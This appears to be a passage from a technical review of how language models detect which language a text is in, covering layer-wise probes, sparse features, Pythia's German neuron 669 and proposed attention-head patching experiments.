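When a token has only one or two neighbours, the context score depends heavily on which words they are. In "Anna die", the context score is 0 and the token's own signal decides, as it should. But if the only neighbour is misleading, such as an English brand name in a German headline, averaging gives it as much weight as a long context. A start token reduces this error by shrinking the context signal, but it shrinks good evidence from short contexts just as much.

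Close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese, or Danish and Norwegian, pose the opposite problem, because each token provides little evidence and a reliable decision needs many of them. If the tokens' scores average 0.1 in favour of the right language, with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 50 independent scores has a standard error of 0.14 and the right sign about 76% of the time. The mean of 1,000 scores would have the right sign 99.9% of the time, but a kernel that decays over 50 tokens cannot use so many. Heads in the second layer could average the first layer's results over a longer stretch, but they would react more slowly to a switch. Martins and Dunn's priming experiment creates such a case in real text by placing a clearly Portuguese sentence before a string that is valid in both languages.

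In closely related varieties the evidence is also unevenly spread. Most sentences are the same in British and American English, and only an occasional word like "colour" distinguishes them. If that word scores 10 and the other 49 tokens score 0, Naive Bayes keeps the full 10 in its total for the rest of the document. A head that attends equally to all 50 tokens averages the scores to 0.2, which is less than the error of 0.5 in predicting a neuron's input, and even that is lost once the word is out of the head's range. A first-layer neuron such as 704 can therefore detect British English while British spellings are frequent, but GPT-2 would need later layers as well to retain the evidence of a single "colour" for several pages.

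## Reading language from hidden states, layer by layer

If early heads bring language evidence to a token, a linear probe should identify the language more accurately from that token's vector after the first layer than from its embedding. Several studies report probe accuracy layer by layer, but some probe a sentence's last token, some a random token, and some the average of all tokens. This choice largely determines whether the results provide any evidence about attention.

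### A jump after the first block

In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, JaeSeong Kim and Suan Lee trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's language (English, Spanish, Chinese, French or German) from the vector at its final token. They repeated this for every layer of six models, with 5,000 training sentences per language. They report that accuracy rose by 76.4 percentage points between the embeddings and the output of the first block (one attention layer and one feed-forward layer).

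| Model | Embeddings (%) | After block 1 (%) | Mean over layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0 | 99.8 | 96.2 |
| OpenMath2-8B | 20.0 | 99.7 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9 | 98.6 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17.8 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| OpenR1-7B | 18.5 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.9 | 93.4 | 85.5 |

The figures in the table imply a mean rise of 77.5 points. A later version, *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2026), gives a range of 73.5 to 80.7 points across models. The discrepancy in overall accuracy is larger. The 2025 text gives a mean of 99.8%, but the table's layer averages range from 85.5% to 96.2%, and counting the embedding layer would explain only two or three points of the gap. Chinese also lagged in two models, with 65.0% after the first block in OpenR1-7B and 76.2% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

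At layer 0, the vector at the last position is just that token's embedding. The probe's accuracy there was about 20%, which is chance for five languages, so it got almost no information about the language from the embedding. The information it detected one block later must have come from other positions, and only attention can move information between positions. This is an inference, since Kim and Lee did not intervene on any head, but it is hard to see another source.

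The layer 0 scores also depend on what the last token was, which Kim and Lee do not say. An ordinary word would have given the probe more information about the language. So would a full stop, at least for Chinese, which has its own ("。"), yet Chinese scored between 0% and 26% at layer 0. In Llama-3.1, all five languages scored exactly 20.0%, and in OpenMath2 they scored 20%, 0%, 0%, 40% and 40%. Scores like these would result if every sentence ended in the same token. The probe would then give the same answer every time, which is right for one language and wrong for the other four, and averaging five training runs would give multiples of 20%. The last token was therefore most likely a padding or marker token, in which case the low layer 0 scores are not evidence about the embeddings of words like "und".

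The jump is good evidence that language information moves between positions in the first block, but weaker evidence that heads average over many tokens. Reaching 99.8% accuracy from one neighbouring token would be hard, because some sentences end in a name or a number, but a few narrow heads that read different tokens might be enough. Heads may also behave differently at a marker than at "die".

An untrained block might produce much of the jump. Heads with small random weights attend almost evenly, so each outputs roughly a random projection of an average over many tokens, which can be enough for a probe to identify the language. Repeating the experiment with the trained embeddings and a randomly initialised first block would show how much of the jump is due to training.

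### Do the probe's directions match the vocabulary?

Kim and Lee also compared each probe direction with the vectors in the model's output table. They assigned every vocabulary token to the language whose direction its vector most resembled, then checked whether the token's text belonged to that language. The match rate averaged about 15%. It was 53% to 70% for English but only 0.3% to 2% for Spanish, French and German. They conclude that models separate languages by structure learned from the training data rather than by surface features of tokens.

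The low match is weak support for this. The rules for assigning tokens to languages recognised Spanish, French and German by characters such as accented letters, so "und" and "nicht" probably did not count as German. The match for Chinese may also reflect only how many Chinese tokens the vocabulary contains, as it would if tokens were assigned at random. In the three Qwen-based models, it stayed between 15.7% and 17.7%, although the share of the vocabulary assigned to Chinese ranged from 23% to 67%. This could also explain why Chinese matched four times as well in these models as in the two English-centric ones. A comparison with random directions would test this explanation.

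### What averaging over a sentence hides

Martins and Dunn instead averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sentence, in the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. After the first layer, the average over $n$ tokens is

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} E[t_i] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} (a_i + m_i),$$

where $a_i$ is what the heads write at position $i$ and $m_i$ is what the feed-forward layer writes there. The first term is an average of the tokens' own signals. A broad head would compute something similar, but here the researchers do the averaging. The result can reveal the language even if no position contains any evidence from its neighbours.

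This is a serious concern in early layers, where vectors still contain much of the original embeddings. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes identify the token itself very accurately in the earliest layers and least accurately in the middle ones.

Martins and Dunn began with 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French. In every layer, at least 96% of the sentences in each language were closest to their own language's mean. For TED talk transcripts, the figure was at least 92%. The sentences are translations of one another, so the clusters cannot come from differences in topic, though they could come from differences in vocabulary.

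Martins and Dunn trained and tested a classifier for about 200 languages on roughly a million sentences. Its macro F1 was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88. A score of 0.91 does not require context, since Meister and colleagues' Naive Bayes identifier did slightly better from token frequencies alone, on a different test with many more labels. The results support Martins and Dunn's main claim that language remains recoverable in the middle layers, which other researchers had described as language-neutral. Martins and Dunn also write that the model uses this information, but clustering and classification cannot show that.

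The curve is different when the probe is given a single, randomly chosen token. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, trained such a probe on BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. Accuracy was 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered. A random token may be a comma, a word piece that many languages use, or the first word of a sentence, with nothing before it. The rise over the first five layers would fit a model that collects evidence from neighbours in several stages. However, the probe had only 80 training sentences per language, which may partly explain why accuracy in the first layer was only 57%.

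Riemenschneider and Frank also probed BLOOM at earlier stages of training. After 1,000 steps, the probe worked well in all layers, and its accuracy in the first layer did not fall substantially until much later. How easily a probe can read language from a layer is therefore a poor guide to how well the model handles that language.

### Sentences that could be Spanish or Portuguese

A better test of context keeps the tokens the same and changes only what precedes them. Martins and Dunn did this with their 70 strings that are valid in both Spanish and Portuguese. They put a clearly Spanish, Portuguese or French sentence (the prime) before each string and measured how far the string's average vector, which excluded the prime, moved towards that language's mean. The string's embeddings are the same with and without the prime, so any movement must come from attention.

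The vectors moved, but least in the first and last layers. The small first-layer shift counts against the idea that early heads strongly affect how a token is represented. Martins and Dunn think the shift is small because these layers contain so much information about the string's own language that a French sentence has little influence. The two readings are compatible, because a strong signal from the string's own language would make the signal from the context look small by comparison.

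Averaging over the string also dilutes the prime's effect. Suppose the prime has 8 tokens and the string 10. A narrow head that reads the current token and the four before it with equal weight reaches the prime only from the string's first four tokens, so on average 20% of its attention goes to the prime. A broad head that reads all available tokens equally would give the prime 62%, but this falls to 24% if a start token takes as much attention as 20 ordinary tokens. A small shift could therefore come from either kind of head, so its size can hardly distinguish them in texts this short.

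A small shift can still affect the model's computation, because cosine distance treats all dimensions alike, while a neuron may have large weights on exactly the few dimensions that carry the context signal. To check whether the shifts were related to language, Martins and Dunn selected the 100 dimensions most informative about language. In several early and middle layers, the shifts after Portuguese and French primes were concentrated in these dimensions, but the shifts after Spanish primes mostly were not. They attribute this to the model already representing the strings as Spanish.

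The first-layer effect looks larger in another of their measurements. Without a prime, 15% of the strings were closest to the Spanish mean in that layer, compared with 92% after a Spanish sentence. Martins and Dunn mention excluding the prime when they measured the shifts, but not when they calculated these percentages, which may therefore include the prime's Spanish words. But 79% of the strings were also closest to the Spanish mean after a French sentence, so much of the change may come from adding any preceding text, or from the positions of these means, rather than from recognising Spanish.

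### Sparse features in mixed-language sentences

Averages over whole sentences cannot show what happens at one borrowed word. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Boyi Deng and colleagues looked at single words. Using 100 sentences translated into ten languages, they searched for features much more active in one language than in the other nine. They then measured these features at a noun at the end of a sentence, with and without the words before it.

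In Gemma 2 2B, a Spanish beginning did more than weaken the French feature at a French noun. It also activated the Spanish feature there, though less than at a Spanish noun. At a Korean noun the Spanish feature rose less than at a French one. Simple addition with a threshold can reproduce this pattern. Let the feature's activation be

$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}(\text{own signal} + \text{context signal} - 4),$$

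with an own signal for Spanish of 3 for the Spanish noun, 0 for the French one and −0.5 for the Korean one. If the Spanish context adds 5, the activations are 4, 1 and 0.5. Without context, all three are zero. (A real Spanish noun activates the feature even on its own, so these numbers are only an illustration.) The formula does not explain why the French feature fell more at French nouns than the Korean feature did at Korean nouns. Perhaps Spanish words are stronger evidence against French, which the model must separate from Spanish more often.

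All these changes were larger in deeper layers than in shallow ones. Evidence from context may accumulate over many layers, or the deeper features may partly reflect the model's prediction that the sentence will continue in Spanish. Deng and colleagues also removed each language's two strongest features, which worsened prediction mainly in that language. In some layers, removing both French features together worsened French prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects. The model therefore uses these features, but this test doesn't separate recognising a language from writing it.

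In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They replaced the feed-forward layers with many sparsely active features and traced how these influence one another. Language-specific features were common in early and late layers, but the early ones often responded to a single token. An early feature that is active only in German text may therefore just detect the word "und". To count as evidence that the model uses context, the feature should also activate at a comma or a name in German text.

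The late features that Harrasse and colleagues studied received language information from early features and from token embeddings. This resembles the proposed mechanism, in which a linear path runs from the embeddings of earlier words to a later language detector. The researchers tested the end of the path by suppressing one language's late features and activating another's, which changed the output language. The graphs therefore mostly explain what determines a model's output language.

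### Different probes on the same vectors

The answer also depends on how one extracts the language. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same vectors. One fits a cluster to each language's vectors and calculates which cluster a new vector probably belongs to. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate vector by the output table to find which words the model would predict from it. The tuned lens does the same after applying a correction learned for that layer.

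In later layers, the logit lens indicated English far more often than the other two methods, which favoured the language of the task. The gap was especially large in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. A vector can lie among other French vectors and still make English words likely when decoded early. Bayazit and colleagues also caution that the output table may not be meaningful for early layers. If the logit lens shows no German at "die" after the first block, the vector may still carry a context signal that the output table cannot decode.

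### Pushing vectors along a probe's direction

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers can change it and observe the predictions. Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald (2023), in *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models*, did this with XLM-R and mBERT, which also fills in hidden words. They trained a classifier to separate, say, English from Spanish vectors in the last layer. They removed the component that the classifier read, trained another classifier on the remainder, and repeated this for four rounds. Then they put the removed components back, enlarged and pointing towards the desired language:

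$$h' = h^{N} + \alpha \sum_{k} s_k\, h^{(k)}.$$

Here $h^{N}$ is the remainder, $h^{(k)}$ is the component that classifier $k$ read, $s_k$ is 1 or −1, whichever makes the component point the right way, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push, usually 3.

In "I ate a ___", where the missing word is "cherry", a push towards Spanish should make Spanish words more likely and English words less so. Across four language pairs, words in the target language gained probability in 98% of cases in mBERT and 92% in XLM-R. The probabilities of words from a third language changed little, so the push did not simply flatten the predictions. The correct translation, "cereza", gained no advantage over a random Spanish word such as "lápiz" ("pencil"). The direction therefore affects the language of the prediction but has little effect on its meaning.

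This is causal evidence, but from the last layer, just before the model chooses a word. It shows that the direction influences the output language, not how the model recognised the sentence as English. The removal was also incomplete. In XLM-R, the classifiers fell to chance only after about 32 rounds, by which time the model's predictions had become gibberish, so Srinivasan and colleagues stopped earlier and accepted that some language information remained.

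### When readable information goes unused

A probe can recover information that the model does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed this with synthetic data, where probes recovered a property with high accuracy even though the model did not need it for its task. Language evidence in early layers could also be an unused by-product. In GPT-2's contextual heads, German words pass through the same value-output circuits as topic words, so a probe might detect German in the heads' output even if no neuron responded to it.

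A probe may also learn the task by itself. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a control, introduced by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, that gives each word an arbitrary label and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. For language identification, the control would assign every token to one of two invented languages. If the probe does nearly as well on these as on German and English, it may be recognising tokens it has seen before.

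Accuracy alone may not show whether a probe has memorised its labels or learned a simple rule. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case in which a probe reached 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control. The description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, was 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control. Memorised labels take many more bits than labels that follow a simple rule.

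Training and testing the probe only on vectors at "die", half from German text and half from English, prevents it from relying on memorised tokens. In a model with rotary encodings, all the layer-0 vectors are identical, so accuracy there is exactly 50%, and anything above 50% after the first block comes from attention. Putting more names and numbers between "die" and the nearest informative word would then show how far back the heads attend. If accuracy drops sharply after five tokens, the model relies on heads with a narrow range in that layer, but if it stays high after twenty, some head must have a wide range. The test texts should cover new topics and new neighbouring words, or the probe might just learn that "für" often precedes the German "die".

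None of this shows that the model uses the signal. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out a fuller test in four steps. The information must be present, removing it must make the model's predictions worse, removing an equal amount of random information must do less harm, and explicitly restoring the information must bring performance back. The study also recommends more precise methods of removal than repeated classifiers. In mean projection with two languages, one subtracts only the component along the difference $v$ between their means:

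$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot (h - m)}{|v|^2}\, v,$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the means. Afterwards the two means coincide, and the model has lost one direction instead of 32.

Subtracting an unrelated language's direction is another useful control. In *Qwen-Scope*, this had almost no effect on unexpected language switches, unlike subtracting the relevant language's direction. At "die", removing a French direction should do little to the choice between a German and an English continuation. Even a successful removal would leave one ambiguity, because it deletes both the word's own signal and whatever the heads wrote along the same direction. Testing the context signal alone requires changing the heads' output while leaving the embedding of "die" unchanged.

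## A neuron that detects German, and what depends on it

A probe may find language evidence that the model never uses. A single neuron is easier to test, because researchers can overwrite its activation, which is one number, and see what changes. The best-studied case is a German neuron in Pythia 70M, a tiny model by current standards. The two main papers on it, both from 2023, show in detail what depends on such a neuron, but little about how the evidence for German reaches it.

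### One neuron among twelve thousand

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for such neurons with sparse linear probes, each reading at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, a probe has only one weight and one threshold, so it can hardly learn the task itself. If it succeeds, the neuron already separates the classes. Gurnee and colleagues probed for over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

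They expected properties like language to have their own neurons. A model can represent many rare word sequences with a few shared neurons, though this causes some confusion between them. But language matters at almost every token, so the same confusion between languages would harm the model's predictions more.

For languages, they used European Parliament text and averaged each neuron's activation over a passage. A neuron that responds only to French nouns would also pass this test, so they then recorded activations token by token. The neurons they describe were active almost exclusively in one context. One in Pythia 1B activates at the keyword "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. As with "die", the token alone isn't enough to identify the language, so the neuron must be using information from earlier tokens.

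In Pythia 70M, which has about 12,000 neurons, fixing a French neuron at zero raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the actual next token. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, which has about 524,000 neurons, fixing one French neuron at zero raised the loss by only 0.2%. One likely reason is that larger models sometimes split a property among several more specialised neurons. Single neurons with a large effect on a whole language may therefore exist only in small models.

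The French neuron also responded to French names in text that was not French. A weighted sum would produce this error whenever the signal from a name outweighs the signal from its context. Gurnee and colleagues caution that they cannot prove a neuron responds to only one property, since rare exceptions could be hidden among billions of tokens.

### Neuron 669

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied the German neuron in Pythia 70M more closely. Gurnee and Nanda are co-authors, so the two papers are not independent. The neuron is number 669 in layer 3, the fourth of the model's six layers. They collected 10,000 of its activations on German parliamentary text and 10,000 on English text, trained a one-neuron probe on 16,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000, where it reached an F1 score of 0.97.

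This score is evidence that the neuron uses context. The activations probably come from single tokens, since there were only 2,000 passages per language. If a tenth of the tokens are punctuation, numbers or names, and the neuron has no information about the language at any of them, its F1 could not exceed about 0.95 even with no other mistakes. German text also contains many word pieces that occur in English, which would lower the limit further.

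A neuron that responds to Dutch, or to anything that isn't English, would score just as well in the comparison with English. This is less of a concern for neuron 669, because Gurnee and colleagues had tested each language against all the others.

To ablate the neuron, Quirke and colleagues fixed it at its average activation on English text instead of at zero. This removes the information that a text is German but preserves any constant output that other components rely on. The loss on German text rose by more than 10%.

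### Direct and indirect effects

The neuron can have a direct effect on the next token, because the output table turns the vector it writes into higher or lower scores for particular tokens. It can also have an indirect effect, because later heads and neurons can read that vector and change what they write.

Let $n$ be the neuron's normal activation, $\bar{n}$ its average on English text, and $z(n)$ the outputs of all later components when the activation is $n$. If $L$ is the loss, then

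$$\text{direct} = L(\bar{n}, z(n)) - L(n, z(n)), \qquad \text{indirect} = L(n, z(\bar{n})) - L(n, z(n)).$$

To measure the neuron's direct effect, Quirke and colleagues ablated it but replaced the later components' outputs with those from a normal run. To measure its indirect effect, they left the neuron intact but replaced the later components' outputs with those from a run in which it was ablated. The two effects may not add up exactly to the total effect, because the loss is not linear.

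Both effects were large on German text. Multiplying the neuron's output vector by the output table gives its direct effect on each token's score. The neuron strongly raised the scores of 188 common German tokens and hardly changed those of 188 common English ones, with tokens common in both languages left out. By itself, this direct effect is a crude prediction that German text will probably continue with common German words.

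The indirect effect is more specific. Some later neurons respond to the beginning of a common German sequence of tokens and raise the score of the token that completes it, but only when neuron 669 is active. Quirke and colleagues call these sequences contextual n-grams, and selected 189 three-token examples that the fully trained model predicts well and that depend on the neuron mainly through later layers. Ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on these sequences. This increase is not typical of German text, because they chose the sequences for their dependence on the neuron.

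To check that the model was completing each sequence without using the rest of the sentence, the researchers placed the sequence after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common German tokens. Such a prompt has German vocabulary but no German grammar. If the neuron still enables the completion, it can recognise German without word order, as a sum of each token's own language signal would. But a head that reads only the last two or three tokens would also succeed, since every token in the prompt is common in German.

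### The model could detect German long before it relied on the neuron

Pythia's developers saved numbered checkpoints, copies of the model from different points in training. Around checkpoint 10, the model acquired most of its ability to predict both English and German, including nearly all of the selected sequences. Many neurons also began to detect German around then. Quirke and colleagues counted 229 neurons, almost 2% of the model's total, that reached an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training.

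Most of these neurons lost the ability between checkpoints 10 and 15, and ablating them had no noticeable effect on the loss. Quirke and colleagues don't know why so many formed, but they compare them to neurons in image classifiers that respond to one class of picture early in training and later stop. The only comparison was with English, so some of the 229 may have detected non-English text in general.

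Neuron 669 kept improving at detecting German, with an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. But at checkpoint 20, ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%. The effect then grew gradually to over 10% at checkpoint 100. The model also came to depend on the neuron to complete the German sequences. Before checkpoint 30, it could complete them almost as well with the neuron ablated, so it had first learned them without relying on the neuron.

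Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, which forms when the model gradually connects two mechanisms it already has. Earlier work had suggested that such circuits form suddenly. The sudden learning around checkpoint 10 may be partly an artefact, because it coincided with the warm-up phase of training, when the updates get larger.

An ablation result therefore applies only to the stage of training that researchers tested. At checkpoint 20, they could have concluded that the model detects German but hardly uses the information, but the same test shows that the finished model depends on it heavily.

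Language detection also appeared in all layers of BLOOM-560M early in training, and it weakened only after about 100,000 steps. Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that the middle layers become more language-neutral as the model starts to share representations between languages, while the last layers still need information about the language to predict the next token. Pythia lost its surplus German neurons much earlier in training, so the cause is probably different.

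### Why connect the two mechanisms?

Connecting the neuron to the sequence detectors did not measurably improve the model's predictions of the sequences. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the connection reduces interference. A small model has to recognise far more sequences than it has neurons, so the detectors overlap and unrelated text can partly activate them. If a detector for a German sequence works only when neuron 669 is active, English text cannot activate it.

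The idea is easy to illustrate with invented numbers. A detector receives 2 from the right German sequence and 1.5 from an unrelated English phrase. With a threshold of 1, it outputs 1 for the sequence and 0.5 for the phrase, which is noise. Now let neuron 669 add 2 in German text, and raise the threshold to 3:

| Input | Before | After | After, with neuron 669 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| German sequence | 1 | 1 | 0 |
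| English phrase | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The detector responds to the German sequence as it did before, which fits the lack of improvement. But it now fails without neuron 669, which fits the growing effect of ablation. If this explanation is right, the benefit should appear in text that used to activate the detectors by mistake, such as English. Quirke and colleagues did not test this, and training could also have made the detector depend on the neuron without any benefit.

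### What supplies the neuron's input

Neither paper traces the heads that bring evidence for German to neuron 669. The architecture rules some of them out. Because Pythia's heads and neurons run in parallel within a layer, the neuron cannot use the heads of its own layer. Information about earlier tokens has to come from the three layers before it, which have 24 heads in total. Leaving out normalisation, the neuron's input is

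$$w \cdot E[t_i] + \sum_{\ell=0}^{2} \sum_{h=1}^{8} w \cdot a_i^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{2} w \cdot m_i^{\ell} + b,$$

where $w$ contains the neuron's input weights, $a_i^{\ell,h}$ is what head $h$ of layer $\ell$ writes at position $i$, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what that layer's neurons write.

Several mechanisms would fit the results. One broad head in the first layer could supply most of the evidence, or narrow heads in successive layers could pass it along. Many neurons in the second and third layers could also each add a little evidence by responding to short phrases such as "für die". Gibson approximated the corresponding heads for GPT-2 small's contextual neurons, but that method does not work with Pythia's rotary encodings. Neuron 669 is good evidence that a model can detect a language and depend on the result, but it doesn't show that early heads average the evidence.

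### Many neurons in larger models

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found hundreds of neurons that strongly encode language. They asked the model for the opposites of six adjectives in nine languages and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer. Language neurons occurred throughout the model, with a large peak in the final layers. No neuron controlled the output language by itself. Among those they list for German, the largest average contribution was 4.5%.

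Some of these neurons may detect a single word of the prompt template rather than a language. Each language has just six prompts, which differ only in the adjective, so a neuron that responds to one word of the template would score perfectly on this test without using any context. One first-layer neuron identifies the German prompts perfectly, but its automatic description mentions only the token "Ant", probably the start of "Antwort" ("answer"). An equally accurate neuron for English responds to "Answer".

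*Language Arithmetics* (2025) also found that the language neurons of recent models are concentrated in late layers, where the output language emerges. Languages with non-Latin scripts had more neurons of their own, while related Germanic or Romance languages shared more neurons with each other.

Harrasse and colleagues measured how specific features are to a language in their small GPT-2-style models. If $p_l$ is the share of a feature's active sequences that are in language $l$, its entropy is

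$$H = -\sum_l p_l \log p_l.$$

The entropy is zero for a feature that is active in only one language and highest for one that is equally active in all five. In the 12-layer models, entropy was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. A model trained without English had the same pattern. In the 4-layer models, entropy was similar in all layers. Pythia 70M has only six layers, so neuron 669's place in the middle of the model is a poor guide to where a deeper model would detect German.

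### How late layers use the early signal

In Harrasse and colleagues' models, a few late features are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. Most of the tokens where they are inactive come at the start of a text, where French, English and German are hardest to tell apart. A detector that needs evidence from several tokens would behave this way. English, the dominant language in the training data, had fewer of these features, which may mean that it serves as a default. In Naive Bayes terms, the prior log-odds would favour English, so the model would need explicit evidence only for other languages.

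Their method cannot identify the heads that carry this evidence. They calculate how strongly an early feature or an embedding influences a late feature by holding the attention patterns fixed and adding up the contributions along every path between the two. A link from "und" to a late German feature therefore shows that evidence from "und" arrived, but we can't tell from the total whether one broad head or a chain of narrow ones carried it.

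Other recent work on late layers concerns code-switching, in which a model unexpectedly changes language while writing. A model that is writing German also reads its own German output, so it is hard here to separate recognising a language from continuing in it. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, attributes the switches to two interacting processes: one maintains the intended language, and the other represents the meaning of the response across languages. Switches tend to occur when the second process becomes too influential and weakens control over the language. Fine-tuning a very small set of language neurons made them less frequent.

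Nie, Schmid and Schuetze, in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, likewise trace unwanted language changes to failures in the final layers. *Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models*, also from ICML 2026, compares three ways of choosing which features of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B to change in order to control the output language. Choosing features by how often they are active worked best, which fits Harrasse and colleagues' finding that some features are active very often.

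Excessive input to a language feature can also make a model switch languages unexpectedly. *SASFT* trained five models to keep this input at an appropriate level, which cut unexpected switches by more than half compared with ordinary fine-tuning. In *Qwen-Scope*, subtracting the feature's direction in the final layer alone reduced switching, and larger subtractions had larger effects. All the attention heads have already run by that point, so the experiment would give the same result whether early heads had averaged many tokens or read only the last two.

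## Testing attention heads by intervention

Ablating neuron 669 in Pythia 70M shows that the model depends on a German detector, but it does not show which attention heads supply the information the detector uses. Finding out would require changing what particular heads add to an ambiguous token's representation while leaving everything else unchanged. No published study appears to have run this full test on early heads. Several have run parts of it on heads deeper in a model, and most of those heads affect which language the model writes in.

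### Texts that differ only in language

The test needs an English and a German text that end in the same token, such as "The water is warm" and "Das Wasser ist warm". "Warm" has the same spelling and meaning in both languages, so only the language of the neighbouring tokens changes. Any difference in a neuron's input at "warm" must therefore come from those neighbours.

"Die" is a harder case because its meaning changes with the language, which also gives it a larger effect on the prediction. A full stop often follows the English verb but almost never follows the German article. Because the full stop is the same token in both languages, its probability indicates how the model treats "die", regardless of which language the model is about to write. After "warm", by contrast, a shift from "and" to "und" could also come from an output-language head.

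The words just before "die" should not reveal the language. One possible pair is "In the last act Hamlet, Laertes, Gertrude die" and "Im letzten Akt sehen Hamlet, Laertes, Gertrude die". Leaving out "and" and "und" makes both sentences slightly odd, but either word would reveal the language. In both texts, at least the last five tokens before "die" are names and commas, so a first-layer head that attends only to those tokens gets no evidence of the language. The texts also need the same number of tokens, which requires some rewriting because GPT-2 splits German words into more pieces.

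### Predicting the effect from the weights

Let $t^G_j$ and $t^N_j$ be the tokens at position $j$ in the German and the English text, and let $r$ be the input weights of a neuron that responds to the surrounding language. Leaving out normalisation, giving a first-layer head $h$ the German neighbours instead of the English ones should change the neuron's input by

$$\Delta_h = \sum_{j<i} A^h_{ij}\,\big[\tau^h_r(t^G_j) - \tau^h_r(t^N_j)\big],$$

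where $\tau^h_r$ is the transported score, the amount the neuron would receive if the head put all its attention on that token.

If the attention weights are recorded from the model, this calculation is only arithmetic and cannot fail. It becomes a real prediction if one replaces the recorded weights with the head's positional kernel and content factors, and calculates the result before running the model on either text. Suppose 20 German tokens with weights of 2% each replace English ones, and the transported scores of the two sets differ by 5 on average. The neuron's input should then rise by 2, which is four times the typical error of 0.5 in the test that accompanied the original description of GPT-2's contextual heads, so the effect should be visible in a single text.

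GPT-2 small is the easiest model to start with, because *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* already identifies six candidate heads. Spanish may be a better test language than German, because neuron 821 is a candidate Spanish detector and nobody has reported a German detector in this model. The test word could then be "come", which means "eats" in Spanish, instead of "die".

Predicting first also prevents researchers from trying all 144 heads and reporting the one that happens to work. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies why a model picks one number when several are correct. It used an approximate calculation to select head 26 in layer 33 before testing the head's actual output. Transferring that output into a run that answered 15 changed the answer back to 17.

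### Patching only what the heads carry

In the main experiment, the model processes the English text, but at the position of "die" the candidate heads receive their neighbours' value vectors from the German run:

$$h'_i = \sum_{j<i} A^N_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \bar{x}^G_j \;+\; A^N_{ii}\, W_O W_V\, \bar{x}_i.$$

The attention weights $A^N$ still come from the English run, and so does the embedding of "die". If a later neuron changes, the cause must be what these heads carried from the neighbours. The result is easiest to compare across texts as a share of the whole gap,

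$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_N}{m_G - m_N},$$

where $m$ is the neuron's input or the log-odds of a full stop, measured in the patched, English and German runs. A share of 1 means that the patch reproduces the full effect of the German text.

An experimenter would patch the six broad heads together, because each may carry only part of the evidence, and then patch the narrow heads as a comparison. In the Hamlet texts, patching the narrow heads of the first layer should change almost nothing, since they read the same names in both texts. Patching those of the second layer could have an effect, because a first-layer head may already have written evidence of German at "Gertrude". Patching one layer at a time would show whether the narrow heads are passing on such evidence.

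Researchers have used value patches to trace other signals. Busigin and Pinter did so in an early layer for words split into pieces. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* traced a pointer to an image region, which a model forms at the word naming a shape and uses later when it answers. Patching the values that 16 heads read made the model answer from the other run's region in 87.5% of cases. Patching only the values at the shape word did so in 47.3%, so that one token supplied much of the signal but not all of it. If a signal is an average over many neighbours, no token should supply more than a small share of it.

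### Removing the language direction from the values

A successful patch shows that the heads carry something that differs between the two texts, but the difference need not be language. To narrow it down, one can use mean projection to remove the language direction from the vectors that the value matrix $W_V$ reads. This subtracts $\lambda_j v$ from each neighbour's vector, where $v$ is the difference between the German and English means at that point and $\lambda_j$ is the neighbour's coordinate along it, on average $+\tfrac12$ for German tokens and $-\tfrac12$ for English ones. The neuron's input then changes by

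$$-\,\Big(\sum_{j<i} A_{ij}\,\lambda_j\Big)\; r^{\top} W_O W_V\, v.$$

The bracket is the head's average of the neighbouring tokens' own signals, and the other factor is how well the head transmits the language direction to this neuron. If the hypothesis is right, the intervention lowers the neuron's input in German text and raises it in English text until the two are nearly equal. The intervention leaves the keys unchanged, so the head attends to the same tokens as before, and the embedding of "die" keeps its own signal.

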